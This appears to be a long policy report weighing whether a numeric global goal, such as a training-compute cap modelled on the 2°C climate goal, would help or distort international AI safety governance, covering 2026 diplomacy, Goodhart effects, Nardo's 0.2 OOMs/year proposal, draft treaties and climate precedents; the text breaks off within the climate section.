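# Would a Numeric Global Goal for AI Safety Help or Distort Governance?

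## What a numeric goal for AI safety would be, and the case for and against one

A numeric global goal for AI safety would be a single number, agreed by many states, that describes either the collective outcome they want from AI or a limit they will not collectively exceed. Climate diplomacy has the 1.5°C and 2°C warming goals, against which countries can measure their efforts. AI diplomacy has no such number, and people disagree about whether it should. Supporters think a number would give governments something definite to act on together. Critics expect it to mislead, invite gaming or go out of date.

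### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments have started to talk about thresholds without specifying any. The President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. (Frontier models are the most capable at a given time.) The first signatories included leaders and ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China was among them. The signatories want mandatory testing before release, access for independent evaluators and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The text does not specify which capabilities or what levels of them.

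Seven weeks later President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a longer text with fewer signatories. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Government of the Netherlands, lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the ability to shut a model down, even during training. All signatories commit to a common evaluation framework and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The declaration contains no numeric goal. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, pointed out that it also lacks shared risk limits and reported the complaint of CeSIA, a French AI safety group, that the text lacks teeth. A threshold requires comparable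 test results, which the standard format would help provide, and an agreed level at which a result is bad enough to require action, which the declaration does not set.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He has not named a figure, and a baseline could be either a number or a list of tests that every developer must run.

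AI safety has never had so much diplomatic activity, but none of it has produced a numeric goal. The two leading AI powers have sent mixed signals. In September, President Donald Trump used his speech to the UN General Assembly to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Within days, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The European Union renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). According to the Belarusian outlet Charter 97, EU ministers then proposed a global agreement after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development (*В ЕС предложили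 заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ*, 2026). On 8 December, Euronews reported that China agreed with calls to keep AI safe and under control (*China says it backs global framework for AI safety*, 2026).

The Global Call for AI Red Lines deliberately asks for limits defined in words rather than numbers. In *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the campaign urged governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. Each red line would prohibit a kind of AI behaviour or use. The campaign offers examples, such as a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, but endorses no particular list and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

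That deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. On 24 September 2026, two of the campaign's three organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which still urged governments to open negotiations on international thresholds. Guterres's timetable runs to November 2027. The September statement also comes closer than the governments' texts to asking for a shared limit. It concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It objects that companies now "set, measure, and judge their own limits" on this, and calls on governments to turn those private limits into one common threshold with independent verification, but it does not propose a value for the threshold.

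### Goals, limits and triggers

"Threshold" is a loose word in these documents, and much of the disagreement about numbers comes from people having different instruments in mind.

A collective goal describes a result that all parties want, such as keeping the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere in the world below one in a million a year. No country can meet such a goal alone, and someone still has to work out who must do what.

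A limit applies to each party separately. For example, a treaty might bar any company from training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. An inspector could check one company against that limit without knowing anything about the others.

A trigger threshold starts duties such as testing or reporting when it is passed, but it doesn't forbid anything. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, past which a developer must carry out extra evaluations and make extra disclosures to regulators. The capability thresholds in the September Call would also be triggers, since crossing one would lead to a meeting of states. A red line, by contrast, is a limit stated in words.

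The same figure can serve more than one purpose. If a treaty banned training above 10²⁵ operations, it would turn the EU's trigger into a limit, and companies would have far more reason to fight over exactly where it was set. A badly placed trigger causes some unnecessary paperwork or misses a model that should have been examined, while a badly placed limit stops harmless work or permits dangerous work.

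These instruments usually rest on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about but cannot measure directly. Nobody can directly measure the safety of the world's AI systems. People can count computing operations, score tests and tally incidents, and hope that these numbers track the danger.

### The case for a number

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the main theoretical argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it too. Noon works because it stands out, even though it has no special merit as a meeting time. Round numbers stand out in the same way.

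An agreed number also creates common knowledge. Every government knows the figure, knows that the others know it, and so on. A private estimate of danger cannot do this, however good it is. A government might be willing to restrain its own AI companies if it expected its rivals to do the same, but without a shared figure it has to guess what level of danger would make them act. With a shared figure, each government at least knows when to expect the others to act.

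The analogy is imperfect because Schelling's two strangers both want to meet, whereas rivals in a technology race may each prefer to go past the limit while everyone else stops at it. A number does not change that preference by itself. It makes a breach easier to recognise, but this helps only if someone is ready to respond. Schelling also thought that limits of kind, such as no nuclear weapons at all, hold better than limits of degree, a view that favours red lines over numbers.

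A number has a second use in what diplomats call pledge and review, where each state chooses its own commitment and all of them then examine progress together. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* considers this arrangement as a model for AI. The Paris Agreement attracted more than 190 parties by letting each country set its own climate target, whereas the binding targets of the earlier Kyoto Protocol probably put some large emitters off. The drawback is that countries can promise too little, or promise what they cannot deliver, and few governments want to criticise others' failures for fear of drawing attention to their own.

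A shared goal makes weak pledges easier to see. Analysts can add up what countries have promised on emissions, estimate the warming that would follow and publish the gap between that estimate and the goal. Nobody can do this with the Paris Declaration on AI. One company's promise to disclose known risks can't be added to another's promise to keep a shutdown mechanism, because they share no unit. For a numeric goal to help here, negotiators would also need a way to convert each pledge into progress towards it.

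A numeric goal would also support accountability to the public, because voters and journalists can check a figure without having to trust the people who chose it, and a company cannot quietly move a limit that others have set. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Finlay led the safety track of a UN meeting in Geneva that drew 170 countries in July 2026. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they say they want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds of what they can do".

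*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, adds an argument from nuclear power. Nuclear regulators require operators to prove that the probability of failure is extraordinarily low before a plant starts up, whether or not the operators yet know how to build a plant that safe. On this view, the right level depends on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently manage. This is probably the best reason to set a number early, before the industry settles on a level that suits it.

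### Four objections

A figure has **false precision** when it is more exact than the knowledge behind it allows. This does harm when people assume the science is equally exact, and then plan and bargain as if small differences in the figure mattered. The risk is high for AI. The OECD-hosted post, which favours strict red lines, says developers probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within one, partly because the models' inner workings are too opaque to support quantitative statements with high confidence. If the goal were one catastrophe in a million years, no one could show that the world was meeting it.

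The usual reply is that a number can work even when everyone knows it is a convention. Drivers do not believe that a road suddenly becomes dangerous at 50 kilometres an hour, but the speed limit still works. Rules stated in words have a similar problem. The same post takes a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems as its hard case, since it is unclear whether the ban covers giving a persuasive answer or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task. The post proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly not, then shrinking the grey area between them case by case. That is slow work, and a number partly avoids it by drawing an arbitrary line.

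**The Goodhart effect** occurs when a measure becomes a weaker guide to what it stands for once people are judged by it. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave the idea its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People under pressure to improve a figure look for the easiest way to move it, which often does nothing about the underlying problem.

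David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) classifies the ways this happens, and two of its categories apply to the cases below. In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without affecting what it used to track. For example, training a model on a safety test's questions raises its score but may not make it safer. In the adversarial variant, a party with its own aims exploits the measure against the interests of the people who set it. For example, a developer facing a limit on training compute might split one large training run into several and report each separately.

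**The permission effect** is the tendency of parties below a limit to move up to it because it marks what is allowed. Without a limit, a cautious party might hold back out of uncertainty or fear of criticism. A limit reduces both concerns because the party can point to it as evidence that its conduct is acceptable.

To see how much this can matter, suppose five parties emit 2, 4, 6, 12 and 16 units of something harmful, 40 in all, and agree that none of them may emit more than 10.

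| Party | Before the limit | Only those above 10 move | All move to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| D | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **32** | **50** |

Every party complies in both outcomes, yet the total falls by a fifth in one and rises by a quarter in the other. D and E give up 8 units between them, while A, B and C have 18 units of unused room below the limit. If those three use a share *s* of that room, the total is 32 + 18*s*, which exceeds the original 40 once *s* passes 8/18, or about 44 percent. The total can rise only if the limit is above the parties' original average, which here is 8. A limit of 6 would bring the total down to 30 even if all five parties moved to it. Negotiators who need the biggest emitters to sign will feel pressure to set the limit above the average.

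Whether AI developers would behave like A, B and C depends on why they are below the limit. Permission to do a larger training run would not help a small company that cannot afford one, but it might help a company that has held back out of caution or because its government was uneasy.

**Obsolescence** occurs when technology changes what a metric measures or offers ways around it, so the same number no longer means what it did. Training compute is an obvious candidate because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Developers could comply with a fixed cap while their models grew steadily more dangerous. The signatories in Paris seem to have had this in mind when they asked for evaluation methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", according to the Government of the Netherlands' text.

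Regular revision is the natural remedy, but it weakens the first argument for having a number, which is that it serves as a focal point. A focal point works because everyone expects it to stay the same. If a committee changes the figure every year, governments have to guess the next change, and every company has a reason to lobby over it.

### The questions for each case

Each of these arguments describes something that may or may not happen once a number exists, so weighing them requires evidence from cases. This report asks the same five questions about nine cases. Some are proposals for AI or existing legal limits on computing, and the rest come from climate, ozone, naval and nuclear arms control, nuclear power and laboratory games.

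1. Did the number coordinate the parties? Signatures are weak evidence. The test is whether parties did something that they would probably not have done without it.
2. Was its precision warranted? A figure can pass either because the science supported it or because everyone understood it as a convention.
3. Did anyone game it? This includes outright cheating and also legal manoeuvres that satisfied the measure while defeating its purpose.
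4. Did parties treat it as permission up to the limit? The parties to watch are those that started below it.
5. Did technical change make it obsolete, and if so, could the parties revise it in time?

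## A 2023 proposal to cap the growth of AI training at 58 percent a year

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a writer on an AI safety forum proposed an equivalent of the 2°C goal for AI. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) called for humanity to keep the growth of AI training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) a year until 2050. Ten to the power 0.2 is about 1.585, so the largest permitted run would grow by about 58 percent a year, doubling every 18 months and growing a hundredfold each decade. Nardo put the actual growth rate at the time at about 0.5 OOMs a year, or just over threefold.

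### A target without a policy or a justification

Nardo credits the 2°C goal with giving countries, organisations and individuals a clear standard to measure themselves against, a sense of urgency and shared responsibility, and a common idea of success. It also let each party know what the others wanted. None of these benefits depends on 2°C being exactly the right temperature. Nardo therefore attached no policy or justification to the AI target, so that people who disagree about both could still support the same figure. The figure came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development.

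Nardo gave some reasons for choosing 0.2. It was roughly the growth rate before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom, and it is a little faster than the improvement in computer hardware. Nardo also argued that the economy needs five to ten years to absorb something like ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit. These reasons support a slower pace than the current one, but not 0.2 over 0.15 or 0.3. The precise value is a convention. That is fine for a focal point until somebody needs to change it, because people who backed the number for different reasons would then want different revisions and have no agreed purpose to judge them by.

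The number is also less memorable than 2°C. It is round only when expressed in orders of magnitude, a unit few politicians use, and one commenter suggested "50%" instead. An early version of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* converted the target incorrectly, giving the doubling time as 8 months until a reader pointed out the mistake.

Another commenter noted a more basic difference from climate policy, which sets no fixed permitted temperature rise per decade. The 2°C goal describes an outcome, whereas Nardo's target restricts an input. Because the target applies to each model separately, in practice it limits individual developers rather than setting a collective goal. A thousand developers could each train a model of the maximum size without exceeding the limit, which leaves plenty of room for a permission effect.

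### The schedule and the models that broke it

Nardo turned the growth rate into a ceiling for each year:

log₁₀(largest permitted footprint) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The "footprint" is roughly the number of operations used to train the model. The 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP, Nardo's estimate of the size of the largest training runs in 2022.

Nardo deliberately chose a base year in the past, because starting the schedule from the largest model on the day of the agreement would give anyone who wanted a looser limit a reason to stall. At 0.5 OOMs of actual growth a year, waiting a year would raise the starting point by 0.5 OOMs but use up only 0.2 OOMs of permitted growth, so every later limit would be 0.3 OOMs higher, or twice as large. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth of frontier training compute at fivefold a year. At that rate the incentive to stall would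 be stronger, since each year of delay would roughly triple every later limit.

Using a past base year is a drawback because the industry had already exceeded the limit when Nardo proposed it and has since moved much further above it.

| Year | Permitted footprint (FLOP) | Largest known training run (FLOP) | Run ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.58 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 32 |
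| 2026 | 6.31 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 79 |

Both estimates of actual runs come from Epoch AI and count only raw operations. The 2026 ratio is probably too low because it uses Grok 4, a 2025 model. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an unofficial figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would be about 200 times the 2026 limit. The problem extends beyond one or two leaders. The limit for 2027 is exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level. It has also projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027.

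Outsiders can't measure the compute used in these runs very exactly. Nardo calculated that OpenAI would have had to hold GPT-4 back until 29 March 2029, assuming that training it took 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI now estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵, which moves the date to August 2028. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from a model's test scores. In its own checks, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size equals about 20 months of permitted growth, so such estimates can't justify a release date precise to the day. Inspectors with access to a developer's records could measure compute far more accurately, but setting a target without a policy doesn't provide for inspectors.

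### Counting efficiency as well as operations

A limit on raw operations restrains developers less and less as algorithms improve. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. Nardo's answer was the "effective training footprint", which starts from the operations used in training and adds several rules:

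- A model built on an earlier model inherits the earlier model's footprint, so a developer can't escape the limit by training in stages.
- A system made by combining several models has the sum of their footprints.
- If a major algorithmic innovation cuts the compute needed to reach a given test score by some factor, the footprint of every model that uses it is multiplied by the same factor.

These rules would block the most obvious ways to game a compute limit, such as splitting one run into several, but they leave others open. A developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the rules don't add the large model's footprint to the small one's. The third rule covers "major" algorithmic innovations, so someone would have to decide which innovations are major and whether better training data counts as one. Nardo acknowledged that the list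 was incomplete and that consultations might replace the whole measure.

The third rule greatly affects how much raw compute developers may use. The effective footprint is raw compute multiplied by efficiency. If the permitted footprint grows by a factor of 1.585 a year and efficiency grows by a factor of *g*, the permitted raw compute changes by a factor of 1.585 ÷ *g*. If efficiency triples each year, that factor is 1.585 ÷ 3 = 0.528, so developers would have to cut the raw compute in their largest training runs by about 47 percent every year.

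A target that appears to let training grow by 58 percent a year therefore requires it to shrink by nearly half. Any efficiency gain above 58 percent a year turns the permitted growth into contraction, and nearly all published central estimates of that gain are well above 58 percent. Nardo left the measure out of the target's wording to keep the target open to everyone, so two governments could endorse it while one expects growth and the other expects contraction.

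How fast the contraction would be depends on which estimate one believes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put the gain at roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) found that the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the truth lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is near the top of the range. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence.)

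The table below applies several of these rates to Nardo's schedule, assuming that each has held steady since 2022. The last column shows how long the largest training run permitted in 2026 would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It is based on a calculation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that these chips can perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days.

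| Efficiency gain per year | Yearly change in permitted raw compute | Raw compute permitted in 2026 (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +58% | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 12.6 years |
| 1.1× | +44% | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 years |
| 2× | −21% | 3.9 × 10²³ | 288 days |
| 3× | −47% | 7.8 × 10²² | 57 days |
| 4× | −60% | 2.5 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 10× | −84% | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |
| 60× | −97% | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 31 seconds |

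If two regulators used Nardo's formula, but one believed efficiency triples each year and the other believed it grows tenfold, their limits for 2026 would differ by a factor of more than 120, and their limits for 2030 by a factor of about 15,000. The 0.2 in the formula hardly matters by comparison. Whoever estimates efficiency would in effect set the limit, and every developer would have a reason to lobby that person.

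It isn't clear which kind of estimate the regulators should use. Nardo's rule concerns the compute needed to reach a given test score, which is close to what MIRI measured when it looked for the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. That would favor an estimate from the severe end of the table, though the 60-fold figure depends on weights that MIRI's analyst chose subjectively. Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and a strict reading of Nardo's rule would exclude gains from data.

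There may be no single multiplier, because some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older kind of neural network with a modern transformer made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A regulator would need a separate multiplier for each size of run. The lower rows of the table are also probably too strict. Researchers estimated the efficiency gains in those rows while training runs were getting bigger, and developers forced to train smaller models would lose some of those gains.

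### The comments and the author's reply

Readers of *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* raised objections that diplomats would probably raise too. One commenter wrote that the ceiling should start from the level the industry had already reached, because otherwise everyone without their own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo replied that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had worked even though it let some countries keep their weapons. The commenter answered that those countries could enforce the treaty by threatening embargo or invasion, while GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The commenter added that several countries outside the treaty had built nuclear weapons anyway.

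Nardo does not make clear what would happen to GPT-4. Under the formula, no model above the limit may exist, so OpenAI would have to withdraw GPT-4. But Nardo described the effect as a moratorium on models exceeding GPT-4, which would let OpenAI keep a lead that nobody else could legally match for six years.

Commenters also thought that a company could ignore the limit, that the world might already have enough computing power for dangerous systems, and that a ban on training spread across many sites would be hard to enforce. Nardo replied that the post proposed a target, like the 2°C goal for global warming, and not a policy.

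This is a fair answer on enforcement, because countries can agree on a goal before they agree on how to reach it. It doesn't answer the complaint about existing models, because choosing 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 determines who is over the limit and for how long, whatever policy comes later. The 2°C goal doesn't divide the burden between countries in this way, which is one reason they could all sign it.

The other main objection was about overhang, the gap between the largest training run the rules allow and the largest that existing hardware could perform. If the overhang is large, someone who breaks the rules can immediately do a much larger training run than anyone who follows them. One commenter therefore wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another pointed out that the proposed limit already does,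 since it doubles every 18 months. A third would accept an overhang, since stopping rule-breakers might be easier than making advanced AI safe in a hurry.

The comparison with Moore's law still roughly holds for a single developer on a fixed budget. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 0.17 OOMs a year since 2023, just below Nardo's 0.2. But the industry's budget has not stayed fixed, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, found that the biggest site could complete more than 20 such runs in a month. At that speed, it could finish the run Nardo would permit in 2026 in about 11 hours. If the limit also counts efficiency gains, permitted raw compute falls while the stock of chips rises, so the overhang widens every year.

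No government or company appears to have adopted the target. The discussions that link to the proposal are forum posts and comments from March to July 2023. It coordinated nobody, so it provides no evidence of how developers would behave under such a limit. It probably failed partly because it called for the leading developer to accept a six-year standstill with nothing in return.

### Fixed caps in draft treaties

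Later proposals dropped the growth rate and returned to fixed limits, this time with policies attached. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a ban on developing, possessing or using any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards. The ban has no exemption for existing models, so it would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

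Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would also ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve any run above 10²² FLOP. The draft is more lenient than Miotti's proposal toward existing models, which people could keep using but could not train further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

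Proposals have not converged on a single compute threshold, though 10²⁴ FLOP recurs and seems to be becoming a focal point. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals with thresholds at different powers of ten, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of these thresholds would trigger oversight, while others would mark the point above which training is forbidden.

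All these drafts face the efficiency problem that Nardo tried to solve with a formula. Miotti's treaty describes its thresholds as "imperfect proxies" that will have to be lowered as algorithms improve and need less compute. Its parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, and a new international agency would adjust them. Annual review may be too slow. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, a cap that was right at one meeting will be ten times too loose by the next. Scholefield and colleagues cite other researchers who want revisions every couple of months.

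The MIRI draft allows faster changes. The head of its technical body could alter a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap automatically, so whichever country wanted a looser cap could get one by vetoing every revision. Under Nardo's footprint, by contrast, the limit on raw compute would have tightened unless someone intervened.

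To stop the drift, Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that makes AI training more efficient and allow larger runs to use only approved techniques. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no alternative. If efficiency tripled each year, the smallest cluster of chips that inspectors must watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold for the yearly gain and also concludes that limits on compute eventually become unworkable if algorithms keep improving unchecked.

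A cap also needs a procedure for raising it, or states that expect large benefits from AI may never sign. Miotti would let the agency lift the ban once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any such condition whether or not the danger had passed, which would shift the Goodhart effect from the cap to the test for raising it. Finke recommends that the treaty set a fixed period and establish an organisation at the start of that period. When the period ends, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development could safely go ahead. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

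## The 2°C and 1.5°C climate goals

The 2°C goal, which Nardo uses as a model for an AI target, started as an economist's rough guess. William Nordhaus wrote in 1975 that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. In 1990 a report from the Stockholm Environment Institute described 2°C as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly. European environment ministers adopted the figure in 1996, and the UN climate talks did the same in Cancún in 2010. Small island states thought it too high and campaigned for 1.5°C. The parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement aim to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

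### From a temperature to a national pledge

No government controls the world's temperature, so scientists and officials had to turn the goal into something governments could act on. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide (CO₂) people have ever emitted. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science panel, put the rate at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 gigatonnes (Gt, or billion tonnes) of CO₂. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on how much more CO₂ people can emit, known as the remaining carbon budget. After allowing for methane and other gases, the IPCC calculated that from the start of 2020 the world could emit 500 Gt for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, or 1,150 Gt for a two-in-three chance of staying within 2°C.

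The budget implies a date by which CO₂ emissions must reach net zero, the point at which people remove as much as they emit and warming roughly stops. If emissions fall in a straight line from 40 Gt a year to zero over *T* years, they total 20*T* Gt. A budget of 500 Gt then lasts 25 years, until 2045, and one of 1,150 Gt lasts until about 2077. The IPCC's detailed models give similar dates, around 2050 for 1.5°C and the early 2070s for 2°C.

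Governments could then put a date into law. In October 2018, a week after the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten a law that required an 80 percent cut in emissions by 2050. They recommended net zero, and Parliament adopted it in June 2019. Britain probably would not have made that change when it did without the 1.5°C goal. In 2020 China promised carbon neutrality by 2060, and in 2021 India promised net zero by 2070.

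The step from the world's budget to each country's pledge is the weakest. Physics limits total emissions but doesn't determine how countries should divide them, and the Paris Agreement has no formula for doing so. If China and India take until 2060 and 2070 to reach net zero, other countries have to get there well before 2050 for the world to average that date, and few have promised to. Negotiators of an AI safety goal would have trouble even with the first step, from the goal to a global limit, because nobody has found a measurable quantity, such as training compute, that predicts the danger of AI as reliably as total emissions predict warming.

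Since 2010, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has published an annual report on the gap between the pledges and the goal. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the October 2026 edition, which compares the following cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions from their 2025 level. "Overshoot" is a period of warming above 1.5°C before temperatures fall back.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
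|---|---|---|
| Needed for the lowest 1.5°C overshoot still available | 18% | 45% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| New pledges, carried out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |

The pledges fall short of both goals.

The 1.5°C figure has also acquired some legal force. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice issued an advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, at the UN General Assembly's request. The Paris Agreement puts 2°C first and makes 1.5°C an aspiration, but the judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the parties' primary temperature goal because they had since backed it at summits in Glasgow and Dubai. The judges also found that countries are not entirely free to set their own pledges, which together must be capable of meeting that goal. They would have had a much weaker basis for these findings if the goal had no number. The opinion isn't binding,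 but litigants can cite it in national courts.

The goal has therefore helped governments agree on an endpoint and a date for reaching it, but it has done much less to cut their emissions in the meantime. UNEP found that 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade, by a total of 1.8 Gt, while 124 increased theirs, by a total of 7.2 Gt.

### Why projected warming fell

Projected warming has fallen since countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. At the time, UNEP expected existing policies to lead to just under 4°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2025). In October 2026, UNEP expected 2.8°C, or 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges in full, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress* gives a somewhat smaller fall, from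 3.6°C to 2.7°C, with little progress in the past five years.

Climate Analytics, a research institute that helps run the tracker and advises small island states, gives the Paris Agreement much of the credit. Its paper *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?* calls the 1.5°C limit the heart of the agreement and argues that the agreement led to national reforms that would not otherwise have happened. The British law supports this, but several other things changed over the same decade.

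Canary Media's *Chart* attributes the better outlook mainly to solar power, wind power and batteries becoming extremely cheap. UNEP notes that solar and wind have repeatedly grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Policy helped make them cheap, but some of the most important policies, such as Germany's solar subsidies of 2000, came long before the Paris Agreement. Symons (2026) reported in May that leading climate scientists no longer considered 4.5°C of warming by 2100 plausible, and credited both cheap renewables and climate policy.

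Some of the fall comes from changes in the calculations. UNEP lowered its current-policy projection from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in a single year, but the abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to new methods and acknowledges that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". UNEP's reports also sometimes differ from one another. In September 2026 UNEP put warming under current policies at 2.6°C, according to Argus Media, and seven weeks later it put it at 2.8°C, a difference too large to be explained by policy changes in that time.

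The statistician Adrian Raftery and two colleagues came closest to testing the Paris Agreement's effect. They split each country's emissions into population, income per person and carbon intensity (CO₂ emitted per unit of economic output), projected each from data up to 2015, and compared the projections with what happened. Raftery explains in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* that carbon intensity fell by about 3 percent a year after 2015, compared with about 1 percent before. The pledges implied a fall of about 4 percent a year. Total emissions still rose by almost 1 percent a year because economic growth more than offset the fall in carbon intensity.

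Raftery's team now expects 2.4°C of warming by 2100, down from 2.8°C on the earlier data. But the Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?*, which explains the same research, gives the earlier figure as 2.6°C, which would halve the improvement. Raftery writes that the data are consistent with an effect of the Paris Agreement but do not prove one. Even if they did, the effect would be that of the whole agreement, including its reporting rules and five-yearly pledges, not of the temperature goal alone. The goal probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody has worked out how much.

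### How exact the goal is

Governments agreed on 1.5°C without agreeing exactly what it meant, because the Paris Agreement measures warming from "pre-industrial levels" but doesn't specify a period. Scientists generally use the late nineteenth century, as Scientific American explains, because thermometers covered enough of the world by then. But industry was already burning a lot of coal. The IPCC's best estimate is that the world had warmed by about 0.1°C between 1750 and the second half of the nineteenth century, though the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.3°C. By UNEP's rule of thumb, global emissions at today's level take five years to cause a tenth of a degree of warming.

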